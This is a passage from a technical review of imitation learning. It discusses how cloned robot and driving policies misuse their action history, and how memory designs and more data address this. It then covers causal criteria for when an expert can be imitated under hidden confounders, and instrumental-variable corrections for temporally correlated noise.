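DAgger has better theory behind it, but its guarantee depends on enough interaction and a well-trained network, so it doesn't show which method is better with a fixed number of questions to the expert. With 1,000 questions, DAgger beat the adversarial method on the five smaller MuJoCo tasks, and with many more it also did better on Humanoid. In CARLA, however, it did worse than keyframe weighting after 120,000 questions and worse than Chuang and colleagues' method after 150,000. The offline fixes are useful, but their success on one task is weak evidence that they will work on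 another.

A better sensor sometimes reduces the need for history. When Wen and colleagues gave the CARLA clones the car's speed, the clone that saw only the current frame completed 43 per cent of drives, the same as the clone that used history with keyframe weighting. The clone that used history without weighting completed 33 per cent. Speed was apparently most of the useful information in the history in that test.

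### Robots that have to remember

Many current robot policies avoid the problem by having almost no memory. They act on the latest camera images or a few recent ones. This is enough to pick up a cup, but not to add exactly two scoops or find a key without searching the same drawer twice.

*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the copycat diagnostic on diffusion policies. These policies start from random numbers and remove noise step by step until a sequence of actions remains. Older policies, which predict a single best action, were more predictable than their demonstrators, as expected. The diffusion policies had the opposite fault, in that their actions depended far less on the preceding ones than the demonstrators' did. Random sampling may explain part of the difference, because it makes any policy harder to predict.

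Their remedy is nearly the opposite of the adversarial one. The policy is trained to reconstruct its past actions from the images as well as predict future ones, which encourages it to keep track of what it has done. At run time it can also generate several candidate sequences and choose the one whose reconstructed past best matches what the robot actually did. On four real tasks that needed memory, including counting scoops and swapping one mug for another, the method succeeded in 70 per cent of trials on average. A policy without history succeeded in 15 per cent, and one with history but no training in reconstructing past actions scored close to zero on three of the four tasks.

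Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, found that the benefit of past-token prediction depends on the task. It averaged 32 per cent on their four real tasks, against 13 per cent for plain history and 14 per cent for no history. It helped with a puzzle, where the arm's past movements show which pieces are already in place. It didn't help in a drawer search, where the arm pulls back the same way whether the drawer was empty or the grasp failed. Their plain-history robots also sometimes behaved like copycats, for instance by making the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper.

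They blame a lack of coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and demonstrations by skilled people cover only a tiny fraction of them. A robot that fumbles a grasp three times has a history unlike any in its training data. To test whether better learning from the same data could help, they took a simulated robot whose task was to type a password and trained it to report how many buttons it had pressed, which is what it needed to remember. This improved its count on unseen demonstrations. But on the robot's own runs, the count's accuracy fell from 86 to 18 per cent, and success at the task fell from 56 to 19 per cent. The result fits Spencer and colleagues' diagnosis of covariate shift better than the idea that the network had merely failed to learn the right feature.

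BPP (Big Picture Policies) therefore changes what the policy sees. About once a second, a separate vision-language model checks whether a given event, such as a drawer opening, has just happened. The policy receives the current images plus one frame from each such event, so a clean run and a clumsy one look nearly the same to it. This raised the average to 54 per cent. The drawer search still succeeded only a third of the time, partly because robots dropped the key inside a drawer, a mistake that no demonstration showed. People also have to specify the important events for each task, and the vision-language model's answers arrive three to five seconds late.

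Similar ideas have reached vision-language-action models, large pretrained models that turn images and a written instruction into robot movements. *MEM* (2026) combines a short window of recent observations with a running written summary that the model updates. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, compress the whole episode into a single vector that tracks progress and separately retrieve the past frames most relevant to the task. On four real tasks, their robot averaged 62.5 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent for a model given sampled past frames and 15 per cent for one with no memory. Most of the gain came from counting repeated actions. When the robot had to follow an object hidden under cups that changed places, their method scored 40 per cent, while the model given sampled frames scored 53 per cent.

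### Giving the robot its past actions on purpose

*ActMem-VLA* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds the robot's memory entirely from the actions it has carried out. This seems to encourage copying, but the paper's example shows why it can work. A robot picks up a piece of fruit, weighs it and puts it in a basket. It holds the fruit above the scale both before and after weighing, and the two moments look almost identical. The arm should move down before weighing and away afterwards, and the robot can use its record of past actions to tell which to do.

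At the traffic light, the car can tell what to do from the scene, so copying its last action is only a shortcut. In the weighing task, the robot uses its past actions as evidence that it has already weighed the fruit. This inference is legitimate even when the actions are the robot's own. It would be wrong only if an action had failed without the robot noticing, as in the drawer search.

The design probably also leaves less room for blindly repeating previous actions. The model produces its movements in ten denoising steps. A small added module that receives the action history controls the first four, which set the general course. The frozen original model, which never receives the history, completes the other six. The experiments measured success, however, and did not measure copying directly.

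On the weighing task, success rose from 10 to 65 per cent. Over four real tasks, it rose from 28 to 51 of 80 trials. In simulation, removing the action history cut success from 80 to 38 per cent when the robot had to lift a bowl seven times, but raised it from 45 to 50 per cent when the robot had to move three bowls round in a cycle.

The next table collects the average success rates on real robots. The tasks and machines differ, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

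| Study | No memory | Plain history | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torne and colleagues | 15% | near zero on three of four tasks | 70% |
| Sobol Mark and colleagues | 14% | 13% | 54% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | 15% | 37.5% (sampled frames) | 62.5% |
| Zhao, Huang and colleagues | 35% | not tested | 64% |

### More data, larger models and longer chunks

More demonstrations reduce the problem. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained nearly 200 policies with histories of up to 80 steps and three amounts of data. In one simulated task, the robot pushes a block to the centre of a table and later pushes it back to the side it came from. Although this task requires memory, policies with long histories did worse than those with short ones when trained on half the usual number of demonstrations, but better when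 trained on the usual number or twice as many. When the robot could grasp the block instead of pushing it, half the data was enough.

The policies failed mostly at handling the block. Those that managed to move it to the centre and back usually chose the correct side, so they had remembered what they needed. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that a long history makes a network overfit when data are scarce, and that this overfitting worsens drift. When data were scarce, training one policy on a mixture of short and long histories made it 1.25 to 2 times as successful as the best plain long-history policy.

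They conclude that simply lengthening the history is less fragile than earlier papers claimed. But all of their "plain" policies reconstructed past actions, as the standard diffusion policy code does, so their results don't show that a longer history works without reconstructing past actions. It is also unclear which part of Torne and colleagues' recipe matters most. That team froze the image-processing part of the network to save memory. Agarwal and colleagues found that freezing contributed to success on some tasks, while Sobol Mark and colleagues found that it did substantial harm.

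On the mug task, Sobol Mark and colleagues found that adding demonstrations at first lowered the success of plain history, perhaps because the new ones were more varied. With enough demonstrations, plain history caught up with BPP.

The case for larger models is weaker, because none of these experiments isolates size. Agarwal and colleagues found that one type of transformer often failed where another network with a similar number of parameters succeeded, so design matters even when size doesn't change. Doubling the depth of the memory module in ActMem-VLA lowered its average success on three simulated tasks from 55 to 43 per cent. *Streaming Visual Memory for Generative World-Action Models* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that predicts future video along with the robot's actions. On six simulated memory tasks, the model succeeded in 23 of 300 episodes without history, 55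 with a window of recent frames, 50 with the full history and 64 with a compressed memory of fixed size. History clearly helped, but the full history did no better than the window of recent frames.

Predicting more actions at a time is a simpler change that has helped. In the password task, Sobol Mark and colleagues compared policies that predicted 50 future actions with policies that predicted 10. On expert demonstrations, both could count the buttons pressed. On the policies' own runs, the error in this count grew 2.9-fold for those predicting 50 actions and 7.2-fold for those predicting 10. Policies trained to predict 50 actions did better even when the robot carried out only 10 before predicting again, so the benefit came from what the network had learned and not just from consulting the history less often.

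Cloned robot policies that choose a new action at every step often fail completely unless they learn to predict actions in chunks, and why chunking helps isn't settled. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) lists this among several puzzles that practitioners know mainly from anecdotes. Simulated demonstrations often don't reproduce the effect, partly because scripted demonstrators behave unlike people. Park and Levine built a benchmark whose scripted demonstrators share key properties of human ones. The effect does appear there, so researchers can test explanations without running hundreds of trials on a real robot.

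## An unseen tail light and the question whether imitation is possible

The fixes for copycat policies can only use information in the recordings. When something is missing, engineers would like to know before training whether any policy could make up for it. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) answers this question with an example from driving. Researchers use drone footage of motorways to learn how people drive. The footage shows each car's position and speed but not its tail lights, and drivers react to the tail light of the car ahead.

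### A driver who always scores 1

Zhang and colleagues reduce the example to variables that are either 0 or 1. Z is the traffic as the drone sees it, L is the tail light, A is the driver's action (speeding up or slowing down) and Y is a score for the driving, which nobody records. The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. Z and a hidden variable U are independent coin tosses, and the rest follows from three rules:

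- L = Z ⊕ U
- A = Z ⊕ L ⊕ 1, when the expert drives
- Y = A ⊕ Z ⊕ L

This gives four equally likely cases:

| Traffic Z | Tail light L | Score if A = 0 | Score if A = 1 | Expert's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The expert scores 1 every time. The drone's record contains only Z and A, and in it the expert takes each action half the time, whatever the traffic. An exact clone therefore chooses each action with equal probability and scores 0.5 on average. No other policy based on Z does better, because each action is right half the time for either value of Z.

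Not seeing the tail light probably matters less on a real road, because the car ahead usually slows down soon after its light comes on, and the drone films it slowing. The example proves only that an imitator can be helpless in some world with this causal structure.

### Matching a score that nobody knows

Imitability is defined relative to a causal diagram and a list of inputs that the imitator may use. The expert's performance is imitable if we can work out, from the record, a policy π that gives the same distribution of scores as the expert in every world that fits the diagram:

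P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

Here do(π) means that the policy π chooses the action instead of the expert. The highway case is not imitable, because the exclusive-or world fits its diagram and no policy succeeds in that world.

Researchers in causal inference more often ask whether a policy's effect is identifiable than whether imitation is possible. An effect is identifiable when the record and the diagram together determine P(y | do(π)). Zhang and colleagues show that identifiability does not imply that imitation is possible, or vice versa.

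Suppose an action A affects a recorded variable W, W affects an unrecorded score Y, and there is no hidden confounder. A policy that draws actions at random with the expert's frequencies will reproduce the expert's distribution of W, and therefore of Y. The expert is imitable even though the score is unknown.

Now suppose that Y is in the record, but a hidden coin toss U affects both A and Y. The expert sets A equal to U, W copies A, and Y is 1 when W equals U. The expert always succeeds, while an imitator that can't see U succeeds half the time whatever it does. With this type of diagram, the record generally reveals how well each policy would do, but that doesn't help here because all the imitator's policies would do equally badly.

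### Reading a causal diagram

The usual guarantee for behavioural cloning requires that the imitator see every variable with an arrow into the expert's action, and that no hidden confounder influence that action, so Zhang and colleagues call it "imitation by direct parents". It doesn't cover the highway example, because the imitator can't see the tail light.

But an imitator can sometimes match an expert without having all of the expert's inputs. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) describes a self-driving car that has no microphone and must imitate a driver who reacts to car horns. The positions of the cars in front, behind and to the side determine whether a horn sounds, so a car with cameras on all sides can work out what the driver heard and match the driver perfectly. Without the side cameras, no policy scores more than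 0.5, while the driver scores 1.

A general test has to distinguish these cases, and it relies on a rule called d-separation. The rule tells us, from the diagram alone, when two variables can carry information about each other. A path between them is any series of connected arrows, whichever way the arrows point. What matters is how the arrows meet at each variable along the path:

- In a chain (→ B →), information passes through B unless we already know B.
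- In a fork (← B →), B is a common cause, and information again passes unless we know B.
- In a collider (→ B ←), B is a common effect. Information doesn't pass unless we know B or something that B affects.

In the last and least intuitive case, two unrelated causes become linked once we know their common effect. Suppose a driver in the next lane brakes if she sees a tail light or if the road is wet. The light and the weather are unrelated, but if we know that she braked and that the light was off, we can infer that the road is wet.

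A set of known variables d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them. To test imitability, we delete the arrows that leave the action, leaving only the back-door paths. We then look for a set Z of the imitator's inputs that d-separates the action from the score. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expert is imitable if and only if such a set exists. The right policy is then π(a | z) = P(a | z), which is ordinary cloning with Z as the only input.

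This criterion is the familiar back-door condition with the extra requirement that the imitator can see everything in Z. A short calculation shows why it is sufficient:

P(y | do(π)) = Σ P(y | do(a), z) π(a | z) P(z) = Σ P(y | a, z) P(a | z) P(z) = P(y)

where the sums run over a and z. With the back-door paths blocked, setting the action and seeing it have the same implications for the score, so we can replace do(a) with a. The term P(y | a, z) may be unknown, but it is the same for the expert and the imitator, so nobody has to measure the score.

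### Three versions of the highway

In the original highway diagram, the tail light L affects both the driver's action A and the score Y. This creates a fork, A ← L → Y, that only conditioning on L could block. The imitator doesn't observe L, so the expert is not imitable.

If we remove the arrow from L to Y, the light affects the score only through the driver's action. The remaining back-door paths all pass through the traffic Z, and conditioning on Z blocks them. A clone that uses the drone's view now matches the expert's score. It replaces the driver's reactions to the light with random variation, but this doesn't lower the score because the light no longer affects which action is better.

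The last version adds a car in the left lane and keeps the light from affecting the score directly. The drone records when this car brakes. It reacts to the same tail light as our driver, and also to the weather, which affects the score. Writing W for its braking, we get the path

A ← L → W ← weather → Y

W is a collider, so the path is blocked unless the imitator uses W. The imitator can safely use the traffic as input on its own, but not with W.

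Suppose the light is on half the time and the road is wet half the time, independently. Our driver brakes exactly when the light is on, and the left-hand car brakes if the light is on or the road is wet. Braking on a wet road causes a skid, so our driver skids in 1/4 of cases. If a clone ignores the left-hand car and brakes at random half the time, it also skids in 1/4 of cases.

A clone that watches the left-hand car learns to brake two times in three when that car brakes, and never otherwise. This predicts the driver's actions better, but it makes the clone's braking depend on the weather, which the driver's braking never did. The left-hand car always brakes on a wet road, so the clone brakes there two times in three and skids in a third of all cases.

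Zhang and colleagues tested this diagram with neural networks on synthetic data based on real drone recordings. They measured the L1 distance between the expert's and the imitator's distributions of scores. This distance adds up the differences in the probability of each score and ranges from 0 to 2. It was 0.0018 for the clone with the right inputs and 0.2937 for the clone with all the inputs, which means the second clone put about 15 per cent of its probability on the wrong scores.

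More data wouldn't fix this. In the dashboard brake light example, a well-trained clone could in principle learn to ignore the light, because the recorded inputs together determined the right action. Here, even a perfect clone that uses all the inputs would act wrongly.

Checking every possible set of inputs would be slow, but Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023) prove in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* that checking one set is enough. If any safe set exists, the set of all the imitator's inputs that affect the action or the score, directly or through other variables, is safe. The left-hand car's braking affects neither, so it is not in this set.

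### How the recorded numbers can help

The criterion covers every world that fits the diagram. A particular record rules out many of these worlds, and some policy may work in all the others even when the criterion fails.

Zhang and colleagues give an example that again uses the chain from A to W to Y, with a hidden confounder of A and Y. It has three independent hidden variables. T and U are each 1 with probability 0.9, and N is 1 with probability 0.1. The rules are A = T ⊕ U, W = A ⊕ N and Y = W ⊕ U. The expert chooses A = 1 in 18 per cent of cases and succeeds in 82 per cent.

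The hidden U distorts the relationship between A and Y, but the front-door formula gets round it by measuring the effect in two stages:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(w | a) [Σ P(y | w, a′) P(a′)]

The outer sum runs over w and the inner one over the expert's possible actions a′. Nothing confounds A and W, so we can read P(w | a) from the record. The only back-door path from W to Y goes through A, so averaging over the expert's actions blocks it.

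If we set A = 0, then W = 0 with probability 0.9. Among recorded cases with W = 0, the success rate is about 0.988 when the expert chose 0 and 0.5 when the expert chose 1. Weighting these by 0.82 and 0.18 gives 0.9. The same calculation for W = 1 gives 0.1, so

P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The imitator should always choose 0, which succeeds in 82 per cent of cases and so equals the expert's success rate. Always choosing 1 would succeed in only 18 per cent. A clone that copies the expert's frequencies succeeds in only 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18, or about 70 per cent, so the imitator has to behave differently from the expert to match the expert's results.

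This calculation needs the score to be in the record, which is often not the case in imitation learning. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for a surrogate, a set of recorded variables that carries all of the action's influence on the score. If a policy reproduces the surrogate's distribution, it also reproduces the distribution of scores. With a surrogate S and an action that each have two values, the policy must satisfy

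π(A = 1) = [P(S = 1) − P(S = 1 | do(A = 0))] / [P(S = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(S = 1 | do(A = 0))]

The result is a valid probability only if the expert's rate of S = 1 lies between the rates that the two actions would produce. The more valuable the hidden information is to the expert, the more likely the expert's rate is to exceed both, and then no mixture of the two actions can match it.

In a test of the method, W was an image of a handwritten 0 or 1. The researchers trained a network for each recorded variable, arranged according to the diagram, until the networks together reproduced the record. They then tried out policies in this model, which is legitimate because every model that fits both the diagram and the record gives the same result for the surrogate. The L1 distance was 0.0634 for this method and 0.1900 for a clone that copied the expert's action frequencies. Even if the search finds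 no suitable surrogate, imitation may still be possible.

### Several decisions in a row

When an imitator makes several decisions, an early mistake can change what its later inputs mean. Kumor and colleagues give an example with two hidden coin tosses, U₁ and U₂. The expert's first action is A₁ = U₁. A reading Z = U₁ ⊕ U₂ then appears, and the expert copies it, so A₂ = Z. The score is Y = 1 ⊕ A₁ ⊕ A₂ ⊕ U₂, which is always 1 for the expert because both tosses cancel.

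The imitator sees Z but neither toss, so it has to guess A₁. Z doesn't help after that, because it reveals U₂ only to someone who knows U₁, so the imitator can't score more than 0.5. Yet this diagram passes an older back-door test for sequences of actions, which checks whether a plan's effect is identifiable.

Kumor and colleagues' criterion works backwards from the last action. For each action, we choose a set of inputs for the imitator and redraw the diagram, replacing the arrows from the expert's reasons into that action with arrows from these inputs. Each action must either pass the d-separation test in the redrawn diagram or have no remaining influence on the score. Kumor and colleagues prove that imitation is possible exactly when some choice of inputs satisfies this criterion, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding such a choice.

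An action has no remaining influence if a later action can repair its mistakes. For example, a driver might hear on the radio which branch of a road is open, move into the lane for it, and follow that lane at the fork. A sign at the fork also shows which branch is open, but the driver doesn't need it. An imitator without a radio has to pick a lane at random. It takes the wrong branch half the time if it then follows its lane, as the driver did, but it is always right if it follows the sign and can still change lanes. The lane and the sign always agree in the recordings, so only the diagram shows which one to use.

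Kumor and colleagues compared ways of choosing inputs on four diagrams with two actions each, using 10,000 randomly generated worlds per diagram. The table shows the average gap, in per cent, between the expert's score and the imitator's.

| Diagram | Inputs from the criterion | Expert's own inputs, where visible | All visible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input is misleading | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
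| The imitator needs an input the expert didn't use directly | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| The second action can repair the first | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Not imitable | none exist | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Gaps of 0.04 or 0.05 are sampling error. Neither simple rule, using everything or using what the expert used, is safe on all the diagrams. But the errors are small. Even where imitation could not be guaranteed, the clones lost only 0.19 per cent on average, far less than in the exclusive-or examples. A negative verdict means only that a serious failure is possible.

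### Arrows that disappear in some situations

An ordinary diagram includes an arrow even if the influence exists only some of the time. Jamshidi and colleagues use the example of a driver who follows a speed limit that the recordings leave out. In heavy traffic, the limit doesn't affect the driver's speed, so an imitator can match the driver, but in light traffic the missing limit is still a problem.

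This extra knowledge can change the conclusion about whether a task can be imitated. Suppose a hidden variable affects the expert's action only in one kind of situation and affects the score directly only in another. An ordinary diagram shows a troublesome fork from the hidden variable to both the action and the score, but this fork doesn't occur in any actual situation. The imitator can then use a separate policy for each kind of situation.

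Imitation is possible only if the expert can be imitated in each situation separately. Jamshidi and colleagues prove that this condition is also sufficient if the variables that define the situations depend only on one another. Treating the situations separately takes more computation, because their number can grow exponentially. Jamshidi and colleagues also prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely.

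Such knowledge can also make a surrogate usable. In the economic example, hidden demand affects both a company's prices and its sales, but during a recession the company ignores demand when setting prices. Data from recessions therefore show how prices affect sales, and sales serve as a surrogate for profit. The calculation also applies the recession figures to periods of growth, which assumes that customers respond to prices the same way in both. That assumption seems doubtful for a real company. On simulated data from a related but more complex model, the expert averaged 1.367, the method 1.358 and two simple clones about 1.19.

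### When hidden influences may be everywhere

*Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies what can be guaranteed with a less detailed diagram. In a Markov decision process, the chances of each next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. In the paper's version, new hidden influences may arise at every step and can affect the expert's action, the reward and the next state.

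In this setting, no policy is guaranteed to do as well as the expert. If every recorded combination has a positive probability, the record is always consistent with a world in which every policy does worse than the expert from every state.

To see why, suppose the expert makes a single decision, taking each of two actions half the time and earning 0.8 on average with either, on a scale from 0 to 1. The record shows what each action earned when the expert chose it, but not what it would have earned in the other half of cases, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The true value of each action is therefore between 0.4 and 0.9. In the worst case it is 0.4 for both, and no imitator can reach the expert's 0.8.

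This approach is called partial identification, and it gives a range where the data don't determine a single answer. Ruan and colleagues use it to design two versions of GAIL for less severe cases. One handles tasks where the hidden influences affect the action and the reward but not the next state, and the other handles tasks where they affect the next state but not the reward. Both look for the policy with the smallest shortfall against the expert in the worst world that fits the data. If that shortfall is zero or less, the policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as the expert.

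The guarantee also depends on prior knowledge about the reward. In the version where hidden factors affect the reward, the method credits the imitator with only the share of each action's reward that the record supports. If the reward might be the same positive amount for every action, the expert would get the full amount and the imitator only part of it. The worst-case shortfall could then never reach zero, so the guarantee requires ruling out such rewards in advance.

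In 1,000 random worlds with hidden influences on both the reward and the next state, imitators consistently did worse than the expert. In a driving simulation where hidden factors such as slippery roads affected only the reward, Ruan and colleagues found that their version of GAIL beat both standard GAIL and behavioural cloning.

### Long tasks and a changing wind

The exact criterion for sequences becomes slow to compute when an episode has a thousand steps or more. Tagor and colleagues shorten the calculation by assuming that a hidden influence lasts only a few steps and that the causal structure is the same throughout. They solve a short version of the diagram and apply the result along the whole episode. Computing the inputs for 2,000 steps took over four hours with the exact method and a few seconds with theirs.

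They then combined these inputs with four learning methods. Earlier sections covered two of them, behavioural cloning and GAIL. SQIL gives the learner a reward of 1 for the expert's recorded steps and 0 for its own, and IQ-Learn infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. The table shows success rates in per cent for the ant-like robot with the misleading compass and for a humanoid robot with a vibration sensor disturbed by hidden tremors.

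| Task | Expert | Causal cloning | Causal GAIL | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Best method using all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6 | 77.9 | 74.1 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 0.0 |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9 | 39.8 | 7.3 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Leaving out the misleading sensor greatly improved the ant's performance. In the humanoid's large maze, even the expert rarely succeeded, and the differences are too small to mean much. The full conditions for imitability don't hold in the ant's maze, because the robot can't sense which way its body points. The inputs were chosen using the theory, but the good results are an experimental finding that the theorem didn't guarantee.

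These failures also depended on a change in the wind between training and testing. Under the original conditions, methods that used the compass scored about as well as those that ignored it, so testing there wouldn't have revealed the problem. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied how strongly the wind disturbed the compass. At 15 per cent of full strength, GAIL succeeded in 80.5 per cent of attempts in the medium maze with the compass and 76.6 per cent without it, so dropping a slightly unreliable input can do more harm than good. At half strength, GAIL with the compass fell to 40 per cent, and SQIL and IQ-Learn with the compass never succeeded.

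Tagor and colleagues also give a small example that we can calculate exactly. A traveller chooses between an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm weather, and a sheltered one, which succeeds three times in four. During the demonstrations it is windy a quarter of the time, so the routes are equally good on average, and the expert takes whichever one it is facing. The imitator can't see which way it is facing and has only a compass that the wind deflects.

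| Policy | Success, windy 1/4 of the time | Success, windy 3/4 of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Clone without the compass | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Clone that follows the compass | 0.688 | 0.396 |

Following the compass hurts performance slightly even in the original weather, and much more when the wind picks up. The example has only one decision, so errors can't build up, and the demonstrations cover every combination of the imitator's inputs. Spencer and colleagues' explanation, that clones fail because they meet situations that were rare in the data, therefore can't account for the result. Giving some recorded situations more weight wouldn't help either, because following the compass is already the best prediction of the expert's action in each one.

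### Where the diagram comes from

All of these methods need someone to supply a causal diagram. Ruan and colleagues point out that the causal knowledge needed to draw one may not be available. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out a single arrow, such as one from a confounder to the action, can lead to the wrong inputs and a biased policy.

Defenders of the approach reply that nobody can avoid causal assumptions. Kumor and colleagues argue that any agent facing hidden variables needs some extra knowledge, and Bareinboim and colleagues observe that every standard reinforcement learning problem already contains an implicit causal model. Cloning with all available inputs, for instance, implicitly assumes a causal diagram without hidden confounders. Even the method of Ruan and colleagues, which is meant to need less causal knowledge, assumes that hidden influences leave either the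 reward or the next state unaffected.

This reply is right that every method needs an assumption, because the frog game and the game in which the host follows the player's choice produce identical records but call for different predictions. It doesn't show, though, that any particular diagram is correct. On the highway, whether imitation is possible depends on a single arrow in the diagram, from the tail light to the score. The drone records neither the tail light nor the score, so no amount of footage can show whether the arrow belongs there, and someone who knows about driving has to decide.

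One cautious response is to include every doubtful arrow. A finding that imitation is possible then still holds if some of those arrows turn out not to exist, but such findings become rarer. Ruan and colleagues prove that there are no such findings when hidden influences are everywhere.

The experiments can't settle how well people draw diagrams, because the researchers mostly built their simulated worlds to match the diagrams they were testing. Kumor and colleagues, for example, altered real drone recordings to fit their diagrams. The results confirm that the methods work when the diagram is right.

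Even an uncertain diagram can help engineers decide what to measure. In the car-horn example, the diagram shows that a car with a full set of cameras doesn't need a microphone, but a car without side cameras must add either those cameras or some way to hear the horns.

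## Noise that the expert cannot see, and instrumental variables

Engineers can add a microphone to a car before the next recording, but they can't measure the wind on a past flight. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot who demonstrates how to fly a quadcopter straight on a windy day. The wind pushes the craft off course, and the log records its actual heading rather than the one the pilot intended. A wind that has pushed the craft to the left is probably still turning it left, so in the log a craft that is on the left tends to turn further left, and a clone learns to do the same. On the next windy day, the clone adds its own swerve to the one the wind causes.

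The wind is an expert-hidden confounder. Because it lasts from one moment to the next, Swamy and colleagues call it temporally correlated noise. Their other examples include a car with sticky brakes and an assistance program that alters a user's commands. More data can't remove the clone's error here, unlike in the dashboard example.

### A slope of 1.5 where the truth is 1

A small linear example shows the size of the error. Suppose the expert always intends an action equal to the state, and a disturbance u affects both the state and the recorded action:

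- s = z + u
- a = s + u

Here z stands for everything else that determines the state. Both z and u are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent. An ordinary regression of the action on the state gives

slope = E[sa] / E[s²] = E[(z + u)(z + 2u)] / E[(z + u)²] = 3/2

although the expert's true slope is 1. When the state is 2, the disturbance accounts for half of it on average, and the same disturbance then adds another 1 to the action. The average recorded action is therefore 3, while the expert intended 2.

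The wrong slope also predicts the recordings better than the expert's own rule does. Its mean squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for the expert's rule, so a test on held-out recordings would favour the wrong policy.

If the log includes z, we can use it to recover the right answer:

slope = E[za] / E[zs] = 1/1 = 1

We can see why by sorting the records by z. Among records with z = 1, the disturbances cancel out, so the state and the action both average 1. Among records with z = 2, both average 2. Comparing the groups shows how the action responds to changes in the state that the disturbance didn't cause.

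A variable that can be used in this way is called an instrumental variable, or instrument. It must meet three conditions:

- It is independent of the hidden confounder.
- It affects the action only through the state.
- It is correlated with the state.

Economists have used instruments since a 1928 study of tariffs by Philip Wright. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* gives an example from air travel. Fares and ticket sales both rise in the holidays, so a naive analyst might conclude that higher fares increase sales. Fuel costs affect fares but not people's wish to travel, so fare changes caused by fuel costs show the real effect of price on sales.

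The calculation also assumes that the disturbance is added to the action. Without an assumption like this, an instrument gives only upper and lower bounds. The method can work even where the graphical test for imitability fails, because additivity rules out many of the cases that the test has to cover.

### An earlier state as the instrument

The quadcopter's log has no separate column for z, so Swamy and colleagues use the previous state. In their model, each gust u affects two successive actions. With π for the expert's policy and T for the rule by which the craft moves,

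sₜ = T(sₜ₋₁, π(sₜ₋₁) + uₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₂)

aₜ = π(sₜ) + uₜ + uₜ₋₁

The gust uₜ₋₁ appears in both lines, which biases the regression. But the craft reached the state sₜ₋₁ before that gust began, so sₜ₋₁ is independent of both gusts in aₜ. It helps predict sₜ because the craft moves only a little in one step. It affects aₜ only through sₜ, as long as the pilot reacts only to where the craft is now. Swamy (2022), in *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, remarks that economists often have to argue at length that an instrument is valid, while here "the arrow of time" provides a valid one automatically.

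The goal is to learn what the expert would do if someone placed the craft in a given state. DAgger could find this out by asking the expert. With the instrument, we can work out the answer from recordings alone, because we need it only for states the expert visited.

Swamy and colleagues offer two algorithms. ResiduIL is a game between the policy π and an adversary f, which sees only the earlier state. The policy tries to minimise, and the adversary to maximise,

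average of [2(aₜ − π(sₜ)) f(sₜ₋₁) − f(sₜ₋₁)²]

The adversary's best strategy is to predict the policy's error. In the linear example, a policy with slope b makes an error of (1 − b)z + (2 − b)u, and an adversary given z can predict the first part. The adversary has nothing to predict only when b = 1, because the first part is then zero.

DoubIL needs a simulator and works in three steps:

1. Clone the recordings, including the bias.
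2. From each recorded state, use the clone and the simulator to generate a new next state.
3. Train a second policy to predict the recorded next action from the simulated state.

The simulated state doesn't contain the gust that disturbed the recorded action, so the false correlation disappears. But in the last step, the algorithm as listed in the paper pairs each recorded action with a single simulated state. If that state contains fresh noise as large as in the linear example, the noise lowers the fitted slope from the correct value of 1 to 0.5. The general theory in the same paper avoids this by averaging the policy's output over many simulated states and matching that average to the average recorded action.

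The experiments used a simulated lunar lander and the simulated HalfCheetah and Ant robots, with four training runs per method. The researchers added fresh random noise to each expert action, plus the noise from the step before. On all three tasks, both algorithms matched the expert's intended actions more closely than cloning did. On HalfCheetah and Ant, they nearly matched the expert's performance given enough data. The noise had exactly the form that the theory assumes, so these results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold on real flights.

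Comparing the two policies can also help detect hidden noise. Swamy and colleagues prove that the clone's action minus the corrected policy's action equals the average disturbance in that state. In the linear example, this is 1.5s − s = 0.5s. A large difference suggests that the recordings contain lasting noise and shows where it matters most. But a bad instrument could also produce a difference, so this check can't confirm that the instrument is valid.

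### How much a weak instrument costs

Only the part of a policy's error that the instrument can predict is visible through it. Swamy and colleagues measure this limitation with κ, the largest possible ratio of a policy's true error to its visible error. In the linear example, z accounts for half the variance of the state, so κ is √2, about 1.4. If z accounted for 1 per cent, κ would be 10, and a policy's true error could be ten times its visible error.

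They prove that the learned policy's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

c × κ × ε × T²

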